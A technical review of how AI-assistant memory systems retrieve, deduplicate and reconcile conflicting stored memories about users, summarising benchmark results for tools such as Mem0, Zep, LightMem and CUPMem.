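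### What diversity does for accuracy

Feng and Fan developed a related method called MemPursuit. It approximates the request's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of the memories it has picked so far. It then picks the memory that best matches the remainder, the part of the request's embedding that the average doesn't reproduce. After each pick, it recalculates all the weights and repeats the process. In the examples above, MemPursuit moved the user's age from 11th place to sixth and Sam's gastritis from 41st to sixth.

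MemPursuit has the same weakness as maximal marginal relevance when it makes its second pick. After the first pick, *a*, the average is just the embedding of *a*, so the remainder is the request minus *a*. If all embeddings have length 1, a candidate's score is

cos(*m*, *q*) − cos(*m*, *a*)

This is twice its score under maximal marginal relevance with λ = 0.5. The Portland memory gets −0.18 and the cat memory gets 0.30. The two methods can choose different memories from the third pick onwards.

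Choosing varied memories improved accuracy on LoCoMo as a whole. At *k* = 10, accuracy was about 74% with the ordinary ranking, 77.1% with maximal marginal relevance and 81.0% with MemPursuit. The differences shrank as *k* grew, and at *k* = 50 the two diversity methods were about one percentage point apart.

MemPursuit does not seem to have lost updated facts often in these tests. On LongMemEval's questions about facts that changed during the conversations, with 50 memories loaded, it got 79.5% right with one language model and 91.0% with another, at or near the best result among the systems compared. But a correct answer requires only the current fact, so a system could score well by loading Portland and leaving out Seattle every time, which would leave the contradiction in the store.

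xMemory also looks for variety, with a more elaborate procedure. The software breaks conversations down into small facts and updates, sorts them into groups, and links groups that are close in subject. It then picks items according to their relevance and how much new ground they cover. An item counts as covered once the software has picked one of its neighbours. So if the records for Seattle and Portland are neighbours and Seattle goes in first, the Portland record gets no credit for covering itself, although it can still get in on its relevance.

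A later step in xMemory could be even more likely to drop contradictions. After choosing its short facts, the software adds the original messages behind them only if they make the language model less uncertain about its answer. A message that contradicts what the model has already read may well make it more uncertain, and the software would then leave it out. Hu and colleagues' main results measure answer quality and cost, not how often this happens.

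### Deleting near-duplicates

Some software goes further and removes any retrieved text that is too similar to another. LangChain's redundancy filter, for example, has a default threshold of 0.95 cosine similarity. In the example from the previous section, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.9608, so the filter would remove one of these instructions as redundant.

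Frias found that the filter, at its default setting, dropped the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time. The range is probably wide because embedding models differ in how close they place contradictory texts. Frias used small sets of short instructions and claims written for the audit, and did not test the filter inside a working assistant. With real memories, the rate could be higher for conflicting short facts such as "User lives in Seattle", which share most of their wording, and lower for remarks from different conversations, which usually do not.

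The filter gives no warning when it drops a text. The context then contains only one of the conflicting instructions, so nothing in it suggests that the model should ask the user which is right. Raising *k* doesn't bring the missing text back. A larger search may find more contradictory texts, but the filter will still remove those that exceed the threshold.

CrewAI applies a stricter version of the same idea before anything reaches the store. When an agent saves several memories in one batch, the software compares them and silently drops the later of any two with a similarity of at least 0.98. If a batch includes a medicine dose and then a correction to it, the software may drop the correction and store only the original dose, so the two never become a conflict pair. This is plausible because the near-copies with one changed fact in Adeola's tests had an average similarity of 0.992 to the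 originals.

Duplicate filters come closest of any step in ordinary retrieval to catching a conflict, because they compare memories with each other as well as with the request. But when two texts are nearly identical, the filter deletes one without checking whether they agree. Having a language model check first would take little computation, since a search with *k* = 20 yields only 190 pairs of memories, and few are likely to exceed a similarity of 0.95. Developers may not know about the problem, however. Frias examined the test suites for four similar components, and none included two texts that shared most of their wording but disagreed.

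## How often both sides of a conflict are retrieved, and whether the model notices

When two stored memories give different values for the same fact, ordinary retrieval usually loads both, so the claim that retrieval keeps conflicting memories apart is mostly wrong for direct contradictions. The claim holds more often when only background knowledge connects the two memories, or when a conflict involves many memories. Even when both sides are loaded, models often reply as if they had seen only one, and models that do describe the conflict seldom ask the user about it.

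### Two versions of one fact

Murshed measured co-retrieval most directly, checking whether the top five results for each question contained both a current and an outdated version of the same fact. They did for 97.4% of questions with cosine similarity and 99.1% with keyword search. Recency weighting, which might have pushed the outdated version off the list, lowered the figure only to 93.6%.

Shortened names such as "Ebrard" lower the current version's rank, but retrieval still usually returns both versions. In a smaller test with 150 facts and shortened names, cosine similarity placed both versions in the top five for 92.7% of questions.

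Murshed also tested ready-made memory software on these 150 facts, this time with full names. The newer of two Mem0 releases and Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, each retrieved both versions for 94.7% of questions. LangMem retrieved both for 17.3% of questions when one language model managed its memories and for 75.3% when another did. LangMem can overwrite an old fact when it saves a new one, leaving only one version to retrieve, but the second model tended to write a single memory listing both values.

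*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 455 numbered statements in which a later statement replaces any earlier one it conflicts with. Many of the newer facts are invented. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. For 74 of the 100 questions, the list contains both an obsolete answer and a newer one. A keyword search retrieved both answers for all 74, even on the smallest budget of 64 tokens, which has room for about four statements.

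Both tests make it easy to retrieve both sides of a conflict. The statements come from templates, so two versions of a fact often differ in little besides the answer, and few facts have more than two or three versions. Neither test covers a store like the one in the earlier example, where a dozen records mention Seattle and one mentions Portland.

### Changes that the user never announces

People often reveal a change without saying that anything has changed. Chao and colleagues built their 400 scenarios around such remarks. They placed each pair of conflicting messages in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and filled the rest with conversations about unrelated subjects. They then asked three questions about each pair. For the cyclist who breaks a leg, these are:

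- a direct question, which asks whether the user still cycles to work
- a false-premise question, which assumes that the user rides every day and asks for a bike maintenance plan
- an indirect request for this week's commute plan, which mentions neither cycling nor the injury

The indirect request is the most like ordinary use, since people rarely quiz an assistant about its memories.

Chao and colleagues examined the top 20 results from LightMem to find out what reached the model. LightMem's replies came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

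| | Direct question | False-premise question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer message retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Both messages retrieved | 71.0% | 70.8% | 52.2% |
| Older message also retrieved, when the newer one was | 92% | 91% | 77% |
| Both retrieved, when at least one was | 71% to 75% | 71% to 78% | 52% to 77% |
| Wrong reply, when the newer message was retrieved | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

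The 92% is 71.0 divided by 77.5, and the 91% and 77% were calculated the same way. They show that when LightMem retrieved the newer message, it usually retrieved the older one too. But they leave out the most harmful cases, where it retrieved only the older message.

The fairer measure proposed in the first section divides the cases with both messages by the cases with at least one:

both / (newer + older − both)

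Chao and colleagues do not report how often LightMem retrieved the older message, but for direct questions that message ranked first in 88.2% of cases, so LightMem retrieved it at least that often. LightMem therefore retrieved at least one of the two messages in at least 77.5 + 88.2 − 71.0 = 94.7% of cases. Among the cases where it retrieved at least one, the share where it retrieved both is between 71%, if it retrieved at least one every time, and 75% (71.0 / 94.7).

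For indirect requests, the older message ranked first in only 25.5% of cases. This does not narrow the range for how often both messages were retrieved, which remains 52% to 77%. So for the requests most like ordinary use, LightMem separated the two messages about a quarter to a half of the time, even with 20 results.

When retrieval returned only one of two conflicting messages for a direct question, it was usually the outdated one. It retrieved the older message alone in at least 17.2% of cases and the newer message alone in 6.5%. This is because a question about cycling to work, for example, resembles the old message about cycling more than the new one about a broken leg.

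These figures are hard to apply to real assistants. Few memories in the test competed with the conflicting pair, so separation would probably be more common for a user who often talks about bicycles. On the other hand, LightMem may never have saved some of the messages it failed to retrieve, and those cases aren't evidence about retrieval. The figures also combine same-attribute and propagated conflicts, so the rate for propagated conflicts alone, where separation seems most likely, is unknown.

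### Conflicts that involve several memories

The more memories it takes to see a conflict, the more likely a search is to miss at least one of them. If a search finds each relevant memory 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both memories in a pair 81% of the time but all the memories in a group of eight only 43% of the time.

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on questions whose answers depend on memories linked by an update, a conflict or a constraint. LightMem missed at least one relevant memory in 61.8% of cases, MemoryBank in 58.9% and Supermemory in 58.0%. These are the strongest figures in favour of the claim that relevance-based retrieval keeps conflicting memories apart. However, an incomplete set of memories can still contain both sides of a conflict, and the paper does not report how often it did.

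The TANGLE benchmark measures something closer to co-retrieval. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 written cases in which a user's memories conflict and nothing in the store resolves the conflict. In one, the user asks which documents to gather for an equipment-damage claim, and the memories include a written policy and an unverified verbal exception. Each case has 8 to 11 core memories, which the researchers turned into conversations for four memory systems to process.

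The model received both sides of the conflict in 91.7% of cases with Letta, 69.1% with Mem0, 47.0% with A-mem and 46.2% with MemOS. Depending on which software a developer chooses, a model can therefore receive both sides of most conflicts of this kind or of fewer than half.

But Yang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the way the systems turn conversations into memories. A system might keep the rule about insurance claims but drop that it came from a phone call. The two statements then no longer look like a written policy and an exception to it, and raising *k* cannot restore the missing detail because it was never saved.

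Some conflicts involve facts that aren't in any single record. For example, a user who refuses to fly and has to stay in Los Angeles until Wednesday night can't attend a meeting in Boston on Thursday, but this only follows from the two records together. *MemDerive* (2026) tests memory systems on facts that have to be derived from several records. There can be more of these records than any search limit allows a system to retrieve, and the conclusion can become outdated without any record of the change. Splitting each question into two simpler ones helped some systems, but none got more than 46.7% right.

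Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEval*, asked questions about Wikipedia articles with many revisions, such as which team an article had named two edits earlier. Across two retrieval systems and two memory systems, the evidence needed for the answer was available in 58.3% of cases. The model still answered wrongly in about 43% of those cases, or 25.2% of all cases. Many of the questions need only one version, so the 58.3% figure does not measure how often both sides of a conflict were retrieved. Accuracy also fell as more revisions separated the requested version from the current one.

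Tao and colleagues found a similar effect of distance in simulated conversations. All six memory systems they tested retrieved the correct memory less often and gave fewer correct answers when 20 to 25 sessions separated the conflicting statements than when 5 to 10 did. A similarity score does not depend on how far apart two conversations took place, so the extra sessions probably worsened the results by adding competing memories or by making it harder for the software to link an update to the original.

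However, Tao and colleagues checked only whether the top three results included the correct memory, not whether they also included the conflicting one. Their results therefore show that distance makes the correct memory harder to find, but not that it keeps conflicting memories apart.

### In the context but not noticed

A correct answer does not prove that a model detected a conflict, since the model can pick the right one without detecting that the memories named two cities.

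The clearest tests of detection leave out retrieval. Chao and colleagues also gave models the chat history directly, shortening it where necessary but always keeping both conflicting messages. The table shows how often the models took account of the change in their replies.

| Model | Type of conflict | Direct question | False-premise question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same-attribute | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
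| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same-attribute | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same-attribute | 30.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Propagated | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Asking directly whether a user *still* cycles to work hints that they may have stopped. A false-premise question assumes that they still cycle, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan after the user has broken a leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly but corrected the user's outdated assumption in only 30% of cases. It may sometimes have detected the conflict and gone along with the user anyway, but the user would still get a maintenance plan with no mention of the broken leg.

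LightMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 17.8%, even though it sometimes failed to retrieve one of the messages. The shorter context apparently helped the model more than the missing messages hurt it. When LightMem had retrieved the newer message, its replies to false-premise questions were still wrong 99% of the time.

The model did not need both memories to avoid those failures. The question assumes that the user cycles every day, so a memory of the broken leg would be enough to expose the conflict. This is the exception to the no-confrontation claim described in the first section, in which the user's own message provides one side of the conflict. GPT-4o-mini almost never detected the conflict this way.

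Chao and colleagues studied attention in two Qwen models to look for a cause. Attention determines how strongly a language model draws on each earlier part of a text as it processes a later part. The newer message comes after the older one, so a model could connect the two as it reads, before it is asked a question.

The researchers found little sign of this. Attention from the question to both messages was much stronger than to neighbouring, unrelated conversations, but attention from the newer message to the older one was much weaker. The models seem to have used each message separately when they reached the question. When they handled indirect requests correctly, they tended to give the newer message relatively more weight. This explanation is only plausible, because the analysis covered at most 20 scenarios in each group and attention patterns do not establish what caused an answer.

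### Right answers without recognition

Tao and colleagues tested recognition more directly. For some conflicts about fixed facts, such as a birthplace, they asked the memory systems whether the history contained contradictory information. A-Mem scored highest, recognising about a quarter of the conflicts (0.2501). Memobase scored lowest (0.0694), although it gave the correct fact 41.7% of the time, more often than all but one of the other systems. It therefore often answered correctly, apparently without recognising the conflict.

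These scores could be low because a system saved only one of the statements, retrieved only one, or gave both to a model that missed the conflict. Tao and colleagues did not record whether the systems retrieved both statements, so the scores don't show which of these happened.

Poikarayil and colleagues controlled for this by choosing the statements themselves. For each of the 74 questions with an obsolete answer, they gave a model four statements. In one version, these were the current fact and three unrelated statements, and in the other, one of the unrelated statements was swapped for the obsolete fact. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones.

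Both models answered every question correctly without the obsolete fact. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%, and in every error the model gave the obsolete answer. Context length cannot explain the drop, because the context contained four statements both times. However, the obsolete answers often matched what the models had learned in training, as with Beaumarchais, so prior knowledge may explain part of the drop. A model's training data usually doesn't include people's home cities, so the effect on personal memories could be smaller.

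The models also had no opportunity to report a conflict, because the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. A model that detected the contradiction and followed the rule would produce the same output as one that guessed correctly. The experiment shows that a model given both facts can still give an outdated answer, but it cannot show how many conflicts went unnoticed.

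Murshed found similar losses with real facts, and adding dates nearly removed them. Two search methods returned the same current statement first for every question and differed only in whether older versions followed it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. When each statement included its year, accuracy was 98.3% with or without the older versions. A memory store that discards dates may therefore leave a model unable to resolve a conflict even if it notices one.

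### Better results with clear evidence

Models do much better when the relevant information is short and explicit. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about past conversations and all the evidence it needed to answer them. It got 36 wrong. Language models acting as judges attributed 16 of those errors (about 5% of all the questions) to using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. The questions come from LongMemEval, where users generally state changes outright.

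Fan and colleagues then wrote a harder benchmark in which one fact depends on another. For example, a team might calculate how many outside annotators it needs from the size of a labelling job, then change the size of the job without redoing the calculation. The conversations state these dependencies explicitly. Even when given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.5-9B each gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time.

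Accuracy rose by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and retrieval systems when software first organised the available information into a list of what was currently true. In a comparison that matched the length and cost of the added text, organising the information accounted for 15 to 32 of those points. Much of the necessary information must already have been available, but the models had failed to put it together.

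A general instruction to think again may not have the same effect. When systems had retrieved all the relevant memories, Xiang and colleagues tested asking the model to reconsider them before replying. Average accuracy was 48.9% with this step and 50.5% without it. Fan and colleagues also found no benefit from turning on DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

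### Noticing a conflict without asking about it

The most encouraging results on detection come from TANGLE. Yang and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all the core memories and six others on related subjects. The user's request did not mention any conflict. Two other models scored the replies on several scales from 0 to 4.

In a subset of 60 cases, one judge gave the models an average score of 3.27 for identifying the conflict, and the other gave them 3.02. These scores are much better than the results on false-premise questions in *STALE*. This may be partly because the models in TANGLE received 14 to 17 short memories instead of a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each conflict also involved several memories, which gave the models more than one chance to notice it.

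A memory search that returns a handful of short records produces a context more like TANGLE's than like the full histories in *STALE*. An assistant with a capable model could therefore notice a good share of the conflicts that its search loads. Surface wording alone would not reveal many of them. A simple program that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

The models were much worse at asking a question that would help resolve the conflict than at noticing it, averaging 1.54 and 1.69 for asking in the same 60 cases. This was every model's lowest-scoring skill across the full benchmark. The problem was worst when a user's behaviour kept changing, as with someone who repeatedly fixes their sleep schedule and then abandons it. Models recounted the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 for faithfulness to the memories, but scored below 0.7 for asking what was going on now.

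To confront the conflict, the assistant would have to ask about it, or revise or mark the memories. A reply that says "your schedule has varied" does none of these, so the next request may load the same memories and produce the same remark. Chao and colleagues kept the memory store fixed during the question-time tests in *STALE*, so even a perfect reply would have left both messages unchanged.

When part of a conflict was missing, both judges also gave models lower scores for describing the tension that remained, whichever memory system had supplied the memories. Xiang and colleagues found that four of five systems answered more accurately when they had retrieved all the relevant memories. These results fit the no-confrontation claim, at least for conflicts between stored memories that the user's request does not mention. Retrieving both sides seems to be nearly necessary for a model to notice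 such a conflict in its reply, but far from sufficient.

Software can label conflicts before passing memories to the model, so that less depends on the model noticing them. In *StateFuse* (2026), stores that preserved and exposed disagreements revealed the contradiction in every task that had one, while plain logs flagged none. In a separate test, agents could verify information before acting, and those using stores that exposed disagreements completed every task. With a store that had reduced each conflict to one value, agents succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on wrong information the other 40%.

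### Newer models and real users

The scores in *STALE* are from early 2026, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, so the figures could change quickly with a different model. A low score for GPT-4o-mini is not evidence about the assistants people use in December 2026.

*TRACE* (2026) later tested a Gemini model on propagated conflicts, using several methods of managing memory. In one group of 64 scenarios, overall scores ranged from 8% to 91% depending on the method. The paper's own system, which tracks whether memories are still valid, answered 92% of the false-premise questions correctly, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the whole history. But such a system partly handles conflicts before the model replies, as does the prototype that Chao and colleagues built to settle conflicts when memories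 are saved. The improvement therefore does not show how often the model would have noticed the conflicts by itself.

It is also unclear how the benchmark questions compare with real requests. Researchers write questions for which the conflict matters, but a runner might ask for a playlist, a pair of socks or the date of the race. Such requests could retrieve only the marathon memory without doing any harm. If so, both memories would be retrieved together less often in everyday use than in the benchmarks, but the difference would overstate the practical problem. The most important rate is for requests where the conflict matters, such as a running plan for next week, and the indirect requests in *STALE* are the nearest substitute.

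No published study has measured how often both sides of a conflict are retrieved together from real users' memory stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash et al.) examined real ChatGPT conversations and the memories saved from them, but studied who initiated the memories, how sensitive they were and whether they were faithful to what users had said. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) also examined real logs and memories, with a focus on health privacy, and neither paper counted contradictions.

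Researchers could use this kind of data to count how many conflict pairs people accumulate. To measure co-retrieval, they would also need to know which memories ChatGPT loaded for each reply. The donated records that Dash and colleagues describe show when ChatGPT saved a memory but not when it used one. OpenAI and the other makers are in a much better position to measure co-retrieval because their own systems select the memories.

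## Checks made when a memory is written

The software can detect a conflict when it saves the second memory, even if no request loads both memories. ChatGPT's background process, which rewrites a profile of the user from many chats, may catch some conflicts this way, and several memory tools for developers explicitly compare new memories with saved ones. Such checks are the main challenge to the no-confrontation claim. If they worked reliably, the software would already have reconciled the marathon and ankle memories, so it would hardly matter whether retrieval kept them apart.

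### Mem0's original procedure

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how the first version of that tool updated its memories. After each exchange, a language model reads the two new messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings. It passes these to the model along with the new fact, and the model chooses one of four operations:

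- ADD stores the fact, if no existing memory means the same thing
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing memory
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts
- NOOP changes nothing

If a user whose store has one record of living in Seattle mentions a new home in Portland, the two statements will have very similar embeddings, so the Seattle record will almost certainly be among the ten that the search returns. The model can then delete it before a later request, such as one for a vet, loads both memories. But if twelve records mention living in Seattle, the search can return at most ten of them, so at least two will remain in the store.

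The sprained ankle is a harder case. The marathon memory may not be among the ten nearest, especially if the user has mentioned other injuries. Even if it is, none of the four operations fits well. The user may still be training for a marathon, so deleting that memory would be a mistake. The model could use UPDATE to note that the training is on hold, but ADD seems more natural, and it would store the injury without changing the marathon memory. No operation lets the model mark two memories as conflicting or ask the user about them.

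### Zep's dated facts

Zep keeps the old fact and gives it an end date. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a store in which each fact links two things, such as a person and a city, and has up to four dates. Two record when the fact was true in the world, and two record when the system learned of it and when the system stopped treating it as current. For example, suppose a user says on July 8 that they moved to Portland on June 1:

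| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | March 2022 | June 1, 2026 | April 2025 | July 8, 2026 |
| Lives in Portland | June 1, 2026 | | July 8, 2026 | |

When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with existing facts on related subjects. If the new fact contradicts an old one and their dates overlap, the software marks the old one as ending on the day the new one began. According to MemoryPlugin's *Updates and Conflicts*, a guide by a company that sells memory software, the model checks only whether the facts contradict each other, and ordinary code works out the dates.

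Zep always gives priority to the newer information, so it could replace a correct birthplace with a later mistake.

Zep can return the closed fact along with the current one, each with its dates. This helps explain why Zep's Graphiti software usually retrieved both versions of a fact in Murshed's tests. If the check worked, the model receives two statements that no longer conflict, because one describes where the user used to live.

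The check does not always prevent outdated answers. In tests reported in *Fortunate Recall* (2026), Graphiti gave outdated results in 27% of 75 cases where a user had replaced a preference, and in 43% of 44 cases where a fact had several versions. These figures do not show whether Graphiti missed the contradictions or closed the old facts and returned them anyway.

### Mem0 stops checking for contradictions

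In April 2026, Mem0 dropped the procedure that Chhikara and colleagues had described. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) says that the new version only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the software stores the new city and keeps the old one. The migration guide, Mem0's *Platform*, warns customers that their memory counts will keep growing. Mem0 relies on retrieval to rank current information higher.

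Mem0 gives two main reasons for removing the second model call, which compared new facts with old ones. Removing it cut the typical time to save memories from about two seconds to one. It also prevented lost information, since updates sometimes erased important details of the original fact and deletions sometimes removed things that would have mattered later. Mem0 argues that knowing a user moved from New York to San Francisco is more useful than knowing only the current city, since the user's old neighborhood may come up later.

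Mem0's scores rose from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval overall and from 79.5 to 93.6 on its questions about updated facts. But Mem0 changed its search method at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from abandoning the check. The new version scored only 35.7 for resolving contradictions on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens. That was its lowest score across BEAM's ten categories, and Mem0 published no BEAM score for the old version.

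A review of the open-source code from May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, found that the software still looks up similar memories before it saves a new one, but only to avoid duplicates and link related records. The model may therefore have the Seattle record in its context while it writes the Portland one. It could then write "User moved from Seattle to Portland", so that anyone who later read that record would know which city is current. But it can no longer change the Seattle record.

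The new version also stores statements by the assistant, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", which the old version often ignored. An assistant built on Mem0 is therefore more likely to remember its own promises, but it can also store two that conflict, and no step reconciles them.

Not all other developers have followed Mem0. Among the recent systems listed in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM only adds records and resolves changes when a question arrives, while MemStrata uses fixed rules to replace old facts.

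### The check relies on the same kind of search

Mem0's original check compared a new fact with ten memories, which is 0.5% of a store of 2,000, and the model never considered the rest. Other systems have similar limits. *LightMem* (2025) describes a tool that saves new memories immediately and reconciles them later, offline. For each memory, it lists a fixed number of the most similar others, and only later memories on that list may change it. In *Memory-R2* (2026), the model receives each new fact with a list of related memories and may update or delete only those. Graphiti searches more widely, using keywords and the links between facts as well as similarity, according to Neo4j's *Graphiti*.

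The search at this stage starts from the new memory instead of a request. This helps it find direct contradictions, because a record of living in Portland is more similar to one of living in Seattle than a question about vets is to either. It can make propagated conflicts harder to find, however. A request such as "Can I still run the marathon on this ankle?" resembles both the memory of the sprain and the memory of the marathon, but when the software saves the sprain, nothing in the new record points to the marathon.

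The software also tends to check a memory only once, when it is written. If that check misses the marathon memory on the day of the sprain, the software may not compare the two until a request happens to load both. A conflict among the three memories about flying, Los Angeles and Boston is even harder to catch, because the search has to find both of the others when the last one is written.

Many assistants could skip the search and give the model every stored memory. Two thousand memories of 20 tokens each total 40,000 tokens, which a current model can read at once, and the ChatGPT users in Zannettou's study had far fewer memories on average. The model could still overlook a conflict in a long list, but both memories would at least be in its context. This approach is harder for systems that store whole conversations and for agents that save new memories all day.

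### Finding a conflict and judging it

A check can fail because the search misses the old memory, or because the search finds it but the model leaves it unchanged. Chao and colleagues measured both steps for LightMem, using the scenarios in *STALE*. When the newer message arrived, the older one was among the top three results in 60.5% of cases. The model, GPT-4o-mini, classified only 3.3% of those older entries as needing an update.

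| What happened to the older memory | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The search did not find it | 39.5% |
| The search found it, but the model left it unchanged | 58.5% |
| The search found it, and the model judged that it needed updating | 2.0% |

The last row is 60.5% × 3.3%, or about 2% (8 of the 400 scenarios). A perfect search with the same judgement would raise that only to about 3.3%, while perfect judgement with the same search would raise it to 60.5%. Poor judgement was therefore by far the bigger problem, although similarity search also missed a large minority of these conflicts.

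Part of the explanation is probably that GPT-4o-mini is a weak model and that *STALE* leaves out explicit corrections. A newer model would probably do better, given how well Gemini 3.1 Pro answered direct questions about same-attribute changes. The question the model is asked may also be a poor one. Someone who enjoys cycling to work still enjoys it after breaking a leg, so there is some reason to be cautious and leave that memory alone. Memory-R2's instructions require this kind of caution, allowing deletion only if a new fact explicitly proves an old one false, "not merely outdated".

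Chao and colleagues also tested Mem0 and Zep with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 scored 8.3% overall and Zep 6.0%. The same model scored 8.7% when given the chat history instead. These scores are for final replies, so they do not separate the two kinds of failure, but they suggest that the tools' checks did little to help with conflicts that users had not announced.

*Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that better judgement can achieve a lot without a wider search. It describes HiCoMER, a system that manages a research team's records. In one example, the team decides to discontinue a compound because it is toxic, while a lab log describes preparing the same compound for another experiment. HiCoMER compares new records only with the most relevant old ones, because comparing them with everything would take too much computation.

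The researchers trained a small language model specifically to make these comparisons. For each old record, it classifies the new information as compatible, neutral or contradictory, then keeps the record or writes a revised version. The original text stays in the store. HiCoMER also has a simple rule that a current team decision overrides an individual's notes.

On records about acute lung injury, the rate of outdated results among the top five was 45.8% for plain similarity search, 28.6% for Mem0 and 14.2% for HiCoMER. Without the write-time check, HiCoMER's rate rose to 30.4%. It rose almost as much, to 29.2%, when the researchers kept the check but removed a component trained to rank valid memories higher.

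HiCoMER's task is easier than a personal assistant's in some ways. A decision to stop using a compound and a log about preparing it both name the compound, so a similarity search should connect them. The researchers also inserted the conflicts themselves. Individual users also have no team decisions to settle which of two memories is right.

### Searching the areas a change affects

A broken leg affects how someone gets to work, whether or not the two memories use similar words. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that tries to use such connections. It files each memory under an area of life and a narrower heading within it. When a new conversation suggests that something has changed, the software collects old memories from three places:

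- the headings that the change directly concerns
- other headings that the change could affect
- a general search of all current memories, limited to *k* results

For the broken leg, the first might be injuries and the second might include commuting and exercise. The model then receives the cycling memory because of where the software filed it, even if its embedding is far from the injury memory's.

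A language model next decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. The last option is useful for the runner because it records that the marathon may or may not still be on, without deleting anything. Replies to later requests may rely only on memories that are still current, and the "unknown" mark prevents the model from treating the old plan as current.

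CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%. This table compares it with LightMem, which had the best score of the existing memory tools:

| System | Type of conflict | Direct question | False-premise question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | Same-attribute | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| LightMem | Propagated | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| CUPMem | Same-attribute | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% |
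| CUPMem | Propagated | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% |

The improvement on false-premise questions is remarkable for a model that otherwise almost never passed them. CUPMem also did nearly as well on propagated conflicts as on same-attribute ones, as a search of affected areas should. But it still failed most of the indirect requests, the kind closest to ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the whole history and no such check, did better on those.

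CUPMem changes the search, the judgement and how the model uses memories in its reply, so the overall gain does not show how much the wider search contributed. Chao and colleagues fixed the headings before the evaluation and independently of the benchmark's list of topics, but they acknowledge that the scheme limits CUPMem to certain parts of a user's life. CUPMem could still miss a conflict that depends on an unforeseen connection, such as the one between macarons and a nut allergy.

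### Embeddings trained to find contradictions

Another approach is to keep the embeddings but change what the search rewards. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, trained a second embedding model so that a text and its contradiction differ a lot in a few entries, while a text and its paraphrase differ a little in many. For two embeddings of *d* entries whose difference is *x*, they measure this with

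H(*x*) = (√*d* − |*x*|₁ / |*x*|₂) / (√*d* − 1)

where |*x*|₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries and |*x*|₂ is the ordinary length. With four entries, the differences (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but the first scores 1 and the second 0. The software adds a multiple of this score to the usual cosine similarity, so it looks for texts that are on the same subject but differ sharply in one respect.

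Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite passages from two collections as paraphrases and contradictions. They then scored how near the top of the results the contradictions came, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.600 to 0.909 on one collection and from 0.595 to 0.967 on the other. Having a model read each pair of texts together would be at least 200 times slower.

The researchers also used SparseCL to clean up a collection they had filled with contradictions. It removed most of them, but only because the researchers supplied one correct version of each passage. SparseCL can find a contradiction but cannot determine which side is right, so a memory system would still need a model or the user to decide.

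Banerjee and Usbeck found that GPT-4's contradictions in these tests had a recognisable style, so a retriever could do well by favouring passages that looked like contradictions, whatever the query. When they replaced each query's learned representation with an average, SparseCL kept between 28% and 79% of its gain over cosine similarity, depending on the collection. Their own method, MOLDCAST, kept more.

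MOLDCAST describes each text with a number of slots. Each slot has a commitment between 0 and 1, for whether the text addresses that slot, and a value. For a query *q* and a stored text *m*, the clash is

K(*q*, *m*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵩ *a*ₘ |*v*ᵩ − *v*ₘ|²

where the sum runs over the *n* slots, *a* is the commitment and *v* the value. Suppose there is one slot, all commitments are 1, and the values are 2 for a query, 2 for its paraphrase and 5 for a contradiction. The query clashes with the contradiction by 9 and with the paraphrase by 0. The paraphrase also clashes with the contradiction by 9, which is the pattern that cosine similarity cannot represent.

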